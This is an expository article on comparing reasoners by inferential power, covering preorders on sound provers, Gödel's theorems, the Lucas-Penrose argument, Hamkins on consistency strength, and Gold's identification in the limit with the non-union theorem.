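# Ranking minds by inferential power: when one intelligence counts as at least as intelligent as another

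## What it means to rank minds by the inferences they can make

The inferential ordering compares two reasoners, whether people, animals or computer programs, by the inferences each can make. An inference is a step from premises, the statements a reasoner starts from, to a conclusion. One reasoner ranks at least as high as another if it can make every correct inference that the other can make, under stated conditions. If each can make some correct inference that the other cannot, the pair is unranked. This cannot happen with IQ tests or AI benchmarks (standard sets of problems), which, unlike the inferential ordering, give each mind a number, because any two numbers can be compared.

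No single work seems to have introduced the ordering. Its parts come from logic and from AI research, where people wanted to describe reasoners who don't see everything that follows from their beliefs. In the usual logics of belief, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, instead gave a robot an initial set of beliefs and a deduction process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. *Logic of Inferable Knowledge* (2017) criticizes many logics for offering only an "idiot" agent with no power of inference or a genius who misses nothing. It proposes an agent that can come to know whatever follows from its existing knowledge by the rules it has mastered.

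The closest thing to an explicit statement of this idea is in *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to write road-transport law for computers. It defines an agent's "logical intelligence" as a set of valid rules of inference, and adds that different agents will have different, perhaps overlapping, logical intelligences. This narrow sense of intelligence naturally raises the question of whether one agent's rules yield everything that another's do, but the paper does not address this question. Its logic comes from *Procedural Semantics for Hyperintensional Logic* (Duží, Jespersen and Materna, 2010), and the topic goes back at least to *Epistemic closure and inferable knowledge* (Jespersen, Duzi and Müller, 2005).

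### The definition

Gutsche (2026), in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, writes Cn_A(X) for the set of all statements that agent A can infer from a set of premises X. Gutsche requires that this set include the premises themselves, that adding premises never remove a conclusion, and that running the agent again on its own conclusions produce nothing new. Gutsche does not state an ordering of agents, but one is easy to define with this notation. For reasoners who make no mistakes (mistakes are discussed below), A ranks at least as high as B if, for every set of premises X under consideration, Cn_A(X) contains everything in Cn_B(X).

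Mathematicians call a relation like this a preorder because every reasoner ranks at least as high as itself and the relation is transitive. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C, because A can make every inference B can, and B can make every inference C can.

Two reasoners are equivalent if each ranks at least as high as the other. They then draw the same conclusions, though they may use different rules. A is strictly above B if A ranks at least as high as B but B does not rank at least as high as A. If neither ranks at least as high as the other, the two are incomparable. A partial order may leave some pairs incomparable, while a total order ranks every pair. (Strictly, a partial order also forbids ties between different items, so the preorder becomes a partial order once equivalent reasoners are treated as a single item.) Height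 orders people totally, but the languages they speak order them only partially. Someone who speaks French and Polish is above someone who speaks only French, and neither is comparable with someone who speaks only Spanish.

### Three reasoners

Suppose three reasoners share four premises: it rained (p); if it rained, the pitch is wet (p → q); Ann or Bob has the key (r ∨ s); and Ann does not have it (¬r). Reasoner A has only modus ponens, the rule that leads from "X" and "if X, then Y" to "Y". A can infer that the pitch is wet (q), but not who has the key. Reasoner B has only disjunctive syllogism, which leads from "X or Y" and "not X" to "Y". B can infer that Bob has the key (s), but not that the pitch is wet. Reasoner C has both rules and reaches both conclusions. C ranks strictly above both A and B, which are incomparable with each other.

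Without the premises about the key, A still infers q but B infers nothing beyond what it started with, so A now ranks above B even though neither reasoner has changed. The first two rows of the table show these results, and the third row adds a new case.

| Premises | A: modus ponens | B: disjunctive syllogism | C: both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, p → q, r ∨ s, ¬r | q | s | q, s |
| p, p → q | q | nothing new | q |
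| p, p → (r ∨ s), ¬r | r ∨ s | nothing new | r ∨ s, s |

A ranking on one set of premises is therefore a much weaker claim than a ranking on all of them. A ranks at least as high as B on all premises only if it does so on every set, so adding more sets can only remove "at least as high as" rankings. For example, A ties with C on the second row alone, but the first row breaks the tie.

In the third row, C reaches s, which neither A nor B can reach alone, because C can feed the output of one rule into the other. C's conclusions therefore go beyond the union of A's and B's. A and B could also reach s by communicating, with A passing r ∨ s to B and B then deriving s. Jespersen and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agents differ in what they know. One agent knows that P implies Q, the other knows that Q is false, and they can learn that P is false only by combining what they know.

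That case also shows why the definition gives both reasoners the same premises. What someone believes depends on what they already know and on how well they reason from it, and the ordering is about how well they reason. A mediocre reasoner with a good library will answer more questions on a subject than a brilliant one who has never heard of it. The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. *Belief and Incompleteness* describes two artificial agents about to play chess. Chess is finite, so its rules determine whether White can force a win, and each agent assumes that the other knows everything its beliefs imply. Since both know the rules, they decide that there is no reason to play. In fact, no foreseeable computer could search the whole game.

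Knowledge and inference can be hard to tell apart. A reasoner that has permanently stored "if p then q" and can use modus ponens behaves exactly like one with a private rule for inferring q from p. The clean solution is to include such background beliefs in the premises given to every reasoner.

### Why only sound reasoning counts

Suppose that a fourth reasoner, D, asserts every sentence, whatever the premises. D's conclusions include everyone else's, so if we compare only the sets of conclusions, D ranks first, above even the best mathematician. D also meets all three of Gutsche's conditions, which are meant to allow for bad reasoners.

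Discarding D's false conclusions would still leave it with every correct one, so the requirement must apply to how the reasoner reaches its conclusions. Reasoning is sound if it draws only true conclusions from true premises, and a conclusion counts only if the reasoner reaches it by sound steps. D infers anything from anything, which is unsound, so it gets no credit. Where nobody can inspect the steps, one can ask yes-or-no questions and penalize wrong answers. D fails this test because it answers yes to both "does q follow?" and "does ¬q follow?"

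The literature on limited reasoners mostly assumes that they make only valid inferences. Jespersen and colleagues require that whatever an agent derives follows from what it knows. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics* (Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym, 2026) defines information by what a receiver can derive, where others define it by truth, but it too admits only valid inferences. Most real reasoners, including people, make mistakes and so don't meet this requirement. A ranking can either leave them out or ignore their unsound rules and compare the rules that remain. The second option covers more reasoners, and it can place a brilliant but careless reasoner above a careful one.

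Soundness does not protect the ordering when the premises contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so whatever D asserts follows from such premises. In Gutsche's everyday example, Alice thinks a certain restaurant is cheap and that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also believes that Bob calls cheap whatever she finds cheap, and that she finds expensive whatever Bob calls cheap. These four beliefs are inconsistent, but Alice never notices because she asks separately how she would class the restaurant and how Bob would, and never combines the answers. A perfect classical logician with the same beliefs could derive that the restaurant is cheap, that it is expensive, and that it is on the moon. The ordering would rank the logician above Alice partly because the logician can derive the claim about the moon. It seems best to rank reasoners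 only on consistent premises and to treat whether they spot contradictions as a separate question.

### What to fix before ranking anyone

A user of the ordering has to fix four things: the premises, the questions, the resources, and how reliably an inference must succeed.

The choice of premises can matter even for extremely simple reasoners. *Inference and Universality*, a blog post by ellahoeppner, treats a mind as a collection of statements plus a rule of inference. In one example, the statements are whole numbers, and one rule adds any two numbers it has while another multiplies them. Starting from 1, the first eventually produces every positive whole number and the second never gets past 1. As long as the starting numbers are positive, addition ranks strictly above multiplication, since every product is a repeated sum. If negative numbers are allowed, this ranking no longer holds, because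 multiplication can get from −1 to 1, while addition starting from −1 produces only negative numbers.

The questions are the conclusions that somebody cares about. Without this restriction, trivial inferences could change the ranking. Suppose B gains a rule that lets it infer, from any statement, "that statement or t". B can then infer p ∨ t, which C cannot, so B is no longer below C, even though nobody wanted to know whether p ∨ t. With a short list of questions, more pairs of minds can be ranked. If the only question is whether the pitch is wet, A is above B on all the premises in the table.

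Resources are the time, memory and number of steps a reasoner may use. *On Games and Computation* (2019) separates two ways an agent can fall short: it may have too few rules, or it may have to stop after applying them a fixed number of times. For example, a new reasoner could have all of C's rules plus a shortcut from p, p → q and q → t straight to t. It is equivalent to C when steps are unlimited, because C can reach t in two moves, but it is strictly above C when only one move is allowed.

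Reliability matters because people and many programs do not give the same answer every time. A reasoner that gets q in nine tries out of ten can infer q by a standard of 85 percent but not by a standard of 95. If two steps each succeed nine times in ten, independently, both succeed only 81 percent of the time, so by the 85 percent standard the reasoner can take either step but not the two in a row. Using one fixed threshold for everybody at least keeps the ordering transitive, while allowing a margin does not. If "at least as high" means "at most five points less reliable on any question", A can be five points behind B, and B five behind C, on the same question. A then ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but A is ten points behind C and does not rank at least as high as C.

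### Why anyone would want it, and its relatives

The ordering is attractive because it needs no test score and no decision about how much each ability is worth. An examiner has to decide how much q is worth relative to s to say whether A or B did better on the four premises, but C ranks above both without any such decision. Suppose an examiner gives marks for each correct conclusion on a finite list, with any positive weights. C will always outscore A and B, but the examiner can put either A or B ahead of the other by choosing the weights. The ordering keeps only the comparisons on which all such marking schemes agree.

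Others have ordered agents without a single score, usually by something other than inference. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls one AI system "more or equally intelligent" than another based on expected reward, and defines a partial order on programs by the reward each claims it will get. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, proposes a partial order based on success across increasingly complex environments. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* is closer to ranking by inference, though it concerns strategies: an "instrumentally efficient" agent must be able to think of any useful strategy that a human could. Samuel Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) comes closest. In it, an agent that knows another's code and knows that the other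 is truthful counts as the more intelligent of the two.

In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) bases the comparison on imitation. An agent B talks either to another copy of B or to A pretending to be B, with equal probability, and has to guess which. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if B guesses right with probability at most one half plus a small tolerance, ε. Mitropolsky admits to not knowing the right value of ε, and proves transitivity only for a special class of agents in a modified experiment. Mitropolsky also claims that any two agents are comparable, which would make the ordering total wherever transitivity holds, but this does not follow from the definition. If two agents each have a habit that the other cannot copy, both will fail the test, and neither will count as at least as intelligent as the other.

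## Comparing reasoners by what they can prove

The inferential ordering is easiest to apply to mathematical proof, where we can compare idealized provers that all use the rules of classical logic and differ only in their axioms. A prover's theorems are all the statements that follow from its axioms, however long the proofs. One prover ranks at least as high as another if its theorems include all of the other's.

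Here a prover's axioms count as part of the prover. If they were treated as shared premises, as background beliefs were earlier, all these provers would tie, because they all use the same logic. If Ada can prove each of Ben's axioms, she can prove everything Ben can, even when both are given the same extra premises. So it is enough to compare what they can prove without extra premises.

A prover is sound if its axioms are true, since classical logic never leads from truths to a falsehood.

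### Why no prover comes top

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that "no proof from PA's axioms ends in a contradiction" becomes a sentence about whole numbers, written Con(PA). Walsh (2021, *On the hierarchy of natural theories*) states Gödel's two incompleteness theorems for any consistent theory that includes a little arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The first is that the theory can neither prove nor refute some sentence, and the second is that it cannot prove its own consistency.

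Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a prover that ranks strictly above PA, because it proves everything PA does and also Con(PA), which PA cannot prove. If PA is sound, the new prover is too, because true axioms never lead to a contradiction and so Con(PA) is true. The same step works for any sound prover that has enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Each such prover therefore has another of the same kind strictly above it, so none is at the top.

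If provers need not be mechanical, the ranking has a top, which is a prover whose theorems are all the true sentences of arithmetic. These include the theorems of every sound prover of arithmetic, but by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no program can list them all.

The sentences that a prover cannot prove can be about subjects other than proofs, such as tiling. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, shows that for any consistent mechanical prover that includes PA, there is a finite set of polygonal tiles that can cover the plane, but the prover cannot prove that they can.

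Alan Turing studied the effect of repeatedly adding consistency statements. PA + Con(PA) cannot prove its own consistency, so one adds that too, and so on. After infinitely many rounds, one can combine all the new axioms and start again. Turing showed that this process can prove any true sentence of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical check", and that it needs only one round after the first infinite run. This is not a way around Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and Turing himself wrote that his theorem was "of no value" for that purpose. As Walsh explains, the consistency statements are not what makes the proof succeed. The proof hides the truth of the target sentence in a contrived description of PA's axioms, so one must already know that the sentence is true to know that the description is correct.

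### Incomparable provers, and what they prove together

PA can be strengthened in more than one direction. Suppose Ada and Ben both accept PA. Consider the theory formed by adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some sentence R is neither proved nor refuted by this theory. Ada adds to PA the axiom "PA is consistent or R is true", and Ben adds "PA is consistent or R is false". Both axioms are true because PA is consistent, so Ada and Ben are both sound.

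Ada cannot prove Ben's axiom. If she could, anyone who accepted PA and assumed that PA is inconsistent could deduce from R that R is false, and so refute R. But R was chosen so that nobody can refute it from those assumptions. The same argument with "true" and "false" swapped shows that Ben cannot prove Ada's axiom, so Ada and Ben are incomparable.

The only theorems Ada and Ben have in common are those of PA, but if they pool their axioms, they can prove that PA is consistent. If R is true, Ben's axiom implies that PA is consistent, and if R is false, Ada's does. Neither could have proved this alone. Ben's axiom follows from the consistency of PA, so if Ada could prove that PA is consistent, she could also prove Ben's axiom, and she can't.

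Pooling sound provers always gives a sound prover, since all their axioms are true. The pool is also the lowest prover that ranks at least as high as each of its members, because any prover that can prove both Ada's axiom and Ben's can prove whatever follows from them. Some sound provers still rank higher than the pool. Ada and Ben's pool has exactly the theorems of PA + Con(PA), so it cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger sound prover can.

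Soundness is essential here because two consistent theories can contradict each other. For example, PA + Con(PA) and the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA are each consistent, but together they prove every sentence.

### Do natural theories line up?

Nobody would adopt Ada's axiom except to illustrate incomparability. Many logicians think that any two theories mathematicians care about can be compared, at least by consistency strength. Theory T has at least the consistency strength of theory S if a fixed base theory, such as PA, can prove that if T is consistent, then S is too.

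Two theories can have the same consistency strength even if neither includes all of the other's theorems. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not settle the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Adding the hypothesis to ZFC produces a theory with the same consistency strength as adding its negation, but the two theories contradict each other, so neither includes all of the other's theorems.

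Walsh lists theories ranging from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, and notes that they can all be ranked by consistency strength, even though they come from different areas of mathematics and some contradict others. The logician Harvey Friedman called this "one of the great mysteries" of the foundations of mathematics. The set theorist John Steel claims that, given any two natural theories, the arithmetic theorems of one include those of the other. If he is right, the inferential ordering is total for natural theories and questions of arithmetic, and pairs like Ada and Ben arise only outside those limits. *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* (2022) reports the same pattern for statements that every whole number passes some mechanical check, but says it may be an illusion caused by having too few examples.

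Hamkins argues that the line is much less impressive than it looks, partly because set theorists built some of it. Many of the strongest theories come from large cardinal axioms, which say that extremely large infinite sets exist. Set theorists often obtained new axioms of this kind by strengthening old ones, and such axioms naturally line up. In other cases, nobody knows how the axioms compare in strength, as with one "supercompact" cardinal and two "strongly compact" ones.

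Another problem is that the standard tools of set theory cannot reveal two theories of incomparable strength, so finding no such pairs with those tools is weak evidence that there are none. Showing that two theories are incomparable requires two models (structures satisfying the base theory's axioms) that disagree about facts of arithmetic, and the standard tools build new models from old ones without changing any arithmetic. This leaves unexplained why axioms from quite separate parts of mathematics sometimes have equal strength. Hamkins accepts that there are prominent cases but thinks there are too few to establish a general pattern.

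Hamkins also offers counterexamples. In one kind, each axiom states that there are at least as many measurable cardinals (a type of large cardinal) as steps that a particular program runs. In fact, none of the programs halts, so all these axioms assert infinitely many measurable cardinals. But ZFC cannot prove that the programs run forever, and different programs give axioms of incomparable strength.

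Another example is a cautious way of listing the axioms of ZFC, one by one, stopping if a proof turns up in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. Hamkins assumes that there is no such proof, so the cautious list contains every axiom of ZFC. It nevertheless has strictly lower consistency strength, because the base theory does not prove that the list never stops early, and a list that stops early is easier to show consistent. Hamkins thinks the cautious list is natural, since mathematicians would stop if they found such a proof. Natural or not, the example counts against ranking provers by consistency strength. The cautious prover and the ordinary one have exactly the same theorems, so they should tie, as they do when provers are ranked by inclusion.

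Hamkins's most relevant example for the inferential ordering involves an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that the usual operations on smaller sets cannot reach. Let T be ZFC plus the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, and let U be ZFC plus the axiom that T is consistent. U has greater consistency strength, and it proves that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. But for each sentence of arithmetic, T can prove that if ZFC proves the sentence, then the sentence is true, and U cannot prove all of these implications. T and U are therefore incomparable by their arithmetic theorems. If T is sound, so is U.

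| Theories | By theorems | By consistency strength |
|---|---|---|
| PA and PA + Con(PA) | PA + Con(PA) is above | PA + Con(PA) is above |
| ZFC with the continuum hypothesis and ZFC with its negation | incomparable | equal |
| ZFC and the cautious list | equal | ZFC is above |
| T (ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal) and U (ZFC + Con(T)) | incomparable | U is above |

Hamkins expects Steel to answer that U is not a natural theory, because someone who thinks that large cardinals are consistent should also say that they exist. That may be good advice for set theorists, but it does not help much in ranking minds, since a cautious person might well accept U's axioms and not T's.

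One could also object that some of Hamkins's examples differ only in nonstandard models, which contain "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Hamkins replies that consistency strength always depends on such models, because all consistent theories rank the same if we consider only the ordinary numbers.

Hamkins mainly objects that nobody has defined "natural", and he challenges those who hold that natural theories line up by consistency strength to replace the word with precise conditions. Several papers pursue this aim. *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022), which came out before Hamkins's paper, looks for substitutes for consistency strength that provably put theories in line. Jeon and Walsh (2023), in *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory*, do this for large classes of set theories, using reflection principles (roughly, statements that what a theory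 proves is true). *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength* (2026) proves that consistency strength itself lines up a smaller class of theories. It remains open whether the conditions in these papers capture what set theorists mean by "natural". Hamkins warns against assuming that natural theories line up and then defining "natural" to make it so.

### Can a machine rank as high as a mathematician?

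If every mechanical prover has a better one above it, one might hope to show that human mathematicians are above all of them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for something close to this. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, opens by claiming that Gödel's theorem proves that minds cannot be explained as machines. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetic that a certain mathematician can.
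2. The machine works from fixed starting points by fixed rules, so what it can prove is the set of theorems of some formal system F.
3. F includes elementary arithmetic and is consistent.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, F has a "Gödel sentence" G, which amounts to the claim that F does not prove G. F does not prove it, so G is true.
5. The mathematician can see that G is true.
6. So the mathematician can prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

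Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the debate, says the argument shows the mind to be only "one respect better and therefore different". In the inferential ordering, this means that the machine does not rank at least as high as the mathematician. It does not follow that the mathematician ranks above the machine, because the machine may prove things that the mathematician never could.

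Adding G to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence, so Lucas can repeat the argument. The statistician I. J. Good objected that Lucas would have to prove he can always do this, and that an engineer could use any such proof to build a machine that does the same. Lucas answers that he only needs to beat whichever machine his opponent proposes.

Others questioned whether people are enough like provers for the comparison to make sense. A person produces only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so a machine with a long enough list could reproduce them all. Lucas accepts this for people who have died but says the question is what a living person could go on to do. That seems right, and the inferential ordering also compares what reasoners can infer, whether or not they ever do.

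The weak point is the fifth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. Most mathematicians are confident that the axioms of a simple system like PA are true, and therefore that PA is consistent, so they rank above a machine limited to PA. But the F in the argument is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can prove, so the mathematician would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. If that reasoning is mechanical and consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem they cannot prove its consistency.

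The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces this objection to Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam, and Rucker (2020) considers Putnam's version the best reply to Lucas. Krajewski (2020), another critic of the argument, accepts that Gödel's theorems imply that we cannot prove our own consistency.

Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also suggests that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all. But the first reply doesn't rule out a contradiction that nobody has noticed, and having to assume that we are consistent doesn't mean we know it. In *This Gödel is killing me* (Lucas, 2003), a reply to a critic who denied that we are entitled to assert our own consistency, Lucas concedes "Maybe not", though he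 rejects the critic's reasons.

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. His version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, again supposes that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, the system that adds to F the statement that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, but under the original supposition F′ also captures my reasoning. I therefore both can and cannot establish the sentence, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

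This version still requires me to know that I am sound, which the philosopher David Chalmers identified as its most vulnerable step. Mathematicians make mistakes. Kempe's supposed proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, was not refuted until 1890. Penrose responds that such errors can be corrected, and that only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true has to be sound. But people can be wrong about which of their beliefs are unassailable, so Penrose still has to show that mathematicians can know this narrower set of beliefs is sound.

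Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, pointed out a different gap. Even if I know I am consistent, I may be a machine too complicated for me to describe, and then I could not write down my own Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that other mathematicians could help. But in *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), he grants Benacerraf that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

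Gödel concluded in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody could ever solve. If the second is true, a machine could rank as high as any mathematician.

### Sentences aimed at one mind

C. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), objects to settling whether minds are machines by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", without defending the view that they are. Whiteley's counterexample, in the wording of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't assert it, it is true and everyone else can say so. Lucas therefore has a limitation much like the one he finds in machines, yet nobody would conclude that other people are a different kind of thing from him.

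Whiteley's sentence also creates a problem for the inferential ordering. A schoolchild who knows no advanced mathematics can follow the reasoning and assert the sentence, so Lucas does not rank at least as high as the schoolchild. One can write a similar sentence about the schoolchild or anyone else. If these sentences count, any two people who can understand them are incomparable under the ordering.

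Formal provers do not have this problem. PA + Con(PA) cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, but neither can PA. Proving that sentence requires proving that the stronger prover is consistent, which the weaker one can't do. By contrast, seeing that Whiteley's sentence is true doesn't require knowing whether Lucas is consistent, since an inconsistent Lucas could not consistently assert it either.

Excluding every sentence that refers to itself would be hard, because Gödel sentences are equivalent to ordinary-looking claims that certain equations have no whole-number solutions. A ban on everything equivalent to a Gödel sentence would rule out Con(PA), the sentence that puts PA + Con(PA) above PA. Hamkins adds that self-reference is used throughout logic and set theory, starting with Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others.

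A better rule is to exclude a sentence when its truth depends on what one of the reasoners under comparison says or believes. This excludes Whiteley's sentence, which is about what Lucas can assert, but keeps Con(PA), which is about numbers and would be true even if there had never been any mathematicians. The exclusion is justified because Lucas can follow the argument for Whiteley's sentence as well as anyone. He can't assert the sentence without undermining it, but that tells us little about how well he reasons. Douglas Hofstadter argued that Lucas could not even believe the sentence, so the obstacle may apply to belief as well as assertion. Even then, Lucas can make the corresponding inference about Whiteley, so neither has shown greater skill.

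The rule has a drawback, because people sometimes want to know what a particular reasoner will say or do. If two forecasters must predict each other's forecasts, a ranking that drops those questions leaves out part of their job. The physicist David Wolpert has proved theorems about reasoners in this position.

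## Comparing learners by what they can learn

Most inference, unlike a correct proof from true axioms, can lead to a false conclusion. A physicist who guesses a law from a hundred measurements may find that the next one refutes it. Ranking reasoners of this kind requires a standard of success other than proof, because no finite amount of data proves that a guess is right.

### Identification in the limit

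In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a standard of success for learners called identification in the limit. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the theory that grew out of it. The learner is a program that studies a function f from whole numbers to whole numbers, which some program computes. It sees f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and after each value it guesses a program that computes f. It identifies f if it changes its guess only finitely many times and its last guess computes f on every input.

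For example, a learner that sees 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 may guess that each value is double the previous one, then have to change its guess when the next value is 31. Gold's standard allows this and doesn't require the learner to know when it has finished. Gold contrasted it with a stricter standard, finite identification, under which the learner must announce that it is right. But as Ambainis points out in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, the theory makes no assumptions about how probable different functions are, so a learner gets no credit for doing well on average.

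Learners are compared by the whole class of functions they identify, because identifying a single function is trivial. A learner that ignores the data and always names the same program identifies whatever function that program computes. Learner A ranks at least as high as learner B if A identifies every function that B does. This is the inferential ordering with data as the premises and a correct program as the conclusion, except that soundness has to be relaxed to let a learner draw false conclusions as long as it eventually stops drawing them.

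### Learning a language from examples

Gold's best-known result is about learning languages, where a language is any set of strings of letters. The learner sees the strings in the language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string eventually appears. The learner has to settle on a correct description of the language whatever the order.

Consider languages whose strings contain only the letter a. If the language is finite, a learner can guess that it consists of the strings seen so far. After the last new string appears, this guess is right and never changes, so this one learner identifies every finite language.

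No learner can identify all the finite languages and also the infinite language made up of all strings of a's. If one could, we could show it "a" repeatedly until it guessed that the language contained only "a", which it would eventually have to do because it can identify that finite language. We could then show it "aa" repeatedly until it guessed that the language contained only "a" and "aa", then move on to "aaa", and so on forever. Every string of a's would appear, so this would be a legitimate presentation of the infinite language, but the learner would fail to identify it because it would never stop changing its guess.

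*Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations* (2020) notes that this combined class is unlearnable in every sense of learning the paper considers. The same argument works for any other infinite language, so a learner that identifies all the finite languages can identify nothing else, and no learner ranks above it. However, a learner that always guesses "all strings of a's" identifies a language that the finite-language learner can't, so the two are incomparable. A sound mechanical prover with enough arithmetic, by contrast, always has a stronger prover above it, because adding a true axiom that it can't prove preserves all its old theorems.

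The result depends on what data the learner gets. The encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* describes Gold's alternative, in which the learner sees every possible string with a label saying whether it belongs to the language. This removes the difficulty, because the learner can guess "all strings of a's" until it sees a string labelled as not belonging, and from then on guess the set of strings labelled as belonging so far.

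Some cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that people are born with abilities specific to language. They argue that if nobody tells children which sentences are wrong, something innate must stop them from settling on a language that is too large. Johnson (2004) reports that views differ about what the theorem shows. Taken alone, the theorem implies only that anyone who can learn an infinite language from examples must be unable to learn some finite ones. It leaves open whether this restriction is specific to language or a side effect of how people learn in general.

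### Two learners that nobody can combine

One result about learning functions involves two simple learners, here called Zoe and Sam. Zoe always guesses that every value after those she has seen will be zero, so she identifies exactly the functions that are zero from some point on.

Sam uses a fixed numbering of all programs. He reads the first value of the function as the number of a program and guesses that program forever. He identifies exactly the "self-describing" functions, whose first value is the number of a program that computes them.

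Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that no single learner identifies all of Zoe's functions and all of Sam's. This is called the non-union theorem. To prove it, suppose that a learner M identifies all of Zoe's functions. We can then construct one of Sam's functions that M fails to identify. By a standard result called the recursion theorem, a program can make use of its own number, so we can write a program, with number e, that works as follows:

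1. Make e the first value of the function.
2. Search through all the finite ways of continuing the list of values so far, until one of them makes M change its guess.
3. Add that continuation to the list and return to step 2.

The search always succeeds. If it failed, M would keep the same guess for every function that begins with the current list. Infinitely many of those functions are zero from some point on, and M is supposed to identify all of them, which it can't do with one guess. The program therefore produces a value for every whole number. The resulting function is self-describing, because its first value is e, but M changes its guess about the function infinitely often.

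A learner can't always combine the two methods by using Sam's program until its output disagrees with the data and then switching to Zoe's guess. Sam's program might run forever on some input and so never produce an output that disagrees with the data. If the function is one of Zoe's, the learner then stays on a bad program. If the learner instead gives up on programs that take too long, it might abandon a correct program that is merely slow. It could return to that program once the output arrives, but with some functions it would have to give up and return infinitely many times.

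*Team and Probabilistic Learning* considers teams of learners that succeed whenever at least one member does, just as a scientific breakthrough needs only one of the competing scientists to be right. Zoe and Sam form a successful team because, for every function in either class, one of them settles on a correct program. However, an onlooker who has to choose between their guesses faces the same problem as the combined learner, and no program can always choose correctly.

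We can always pool sound provers like Ada and Ben, because a proof by one stays a proof whatever the other does. Zoe's current guess may be wrong, and we can't tell from it whether she will keep it. She and Sam are incomparable, and no learner ranks at least as high as both.

Sam's functions are strange because each one contains the answer he has to find, but there are many of them. Zeugmann and Zilles show that any computable function becomes self-describing if one puts a suitable number in front of its values. Learners can also fail to combine without such functions. The finite-language learner and the learner that always guesses "all strings of a's" are both natural, and Gold's argument shows that no single learner can learn everything that either of them can.

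*Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations* reports that two learnable classes may have an unlearnable union even under a more generous standard of success called behaviourally correct learning. Under this standard, the learner may keep switching programs forever, provided that from some point on they all compute the right function.

The non-union theorem implies that no learner identifies every computable function, since such a learner would identify everything that either Zoe or Sam does. So for any learner M there is a computable function g that M misses. A new learner can guess a program for g while the data agree with g, and copy M's guesses once they don't. It identifies g and everything that M identifies, so it ranks strictly above M. Every learner of functions, like every prover, therefore has a better one above it.

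### Ranking sources of help

Gold's language learner fails for lack of information. The argument against it would hold even if the learner were not a program and had unlimited computing power. But the proof of the non-union theorem relies on running M inside another program, so it applies only to learners that are programs. This raises the question of what a learner could do with outside help.

Computer scientists study this with oracles, imaginary devices that correctly answer every question of a certain kind, even if no program could. The halting oracle determines whether any given program will eventually stop. With this oracle, a single learner can identify every computable function by a procedure that Gold introduced. After each new value, the learner guesses the lowest-numbered program that produces all the values seen so far, using the oracle to skip programs that would run forever.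 Every wrong program numbered below the first correct one eventually fails on some value, so the learner settles on the correct one.

Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues, in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, compare the oracle to a fellow student who knows nothing extra about the function but may still be helpful. They rank oracle B at least as high as oracle A if, whenever some learner can identify a class of functions with A's help, some learner can identify that class with B's help. Two oracles have the same "degree of inferability" if each ranks at least as high as the other. Cholak et al., in *Degrees of Inferability*, proved that there are uncountably many such degrees.

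The "omniscient" oracles rank highest, because each allows one learner to identify every computable function. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum worked out exactly which oracles are omniscient, and these include the halting oracle and some weaker ones. The "trivial" oracles rank lowest, because they don't let learners identify any new classes. They include every oracle that a program could replace, as well as some that no program could.

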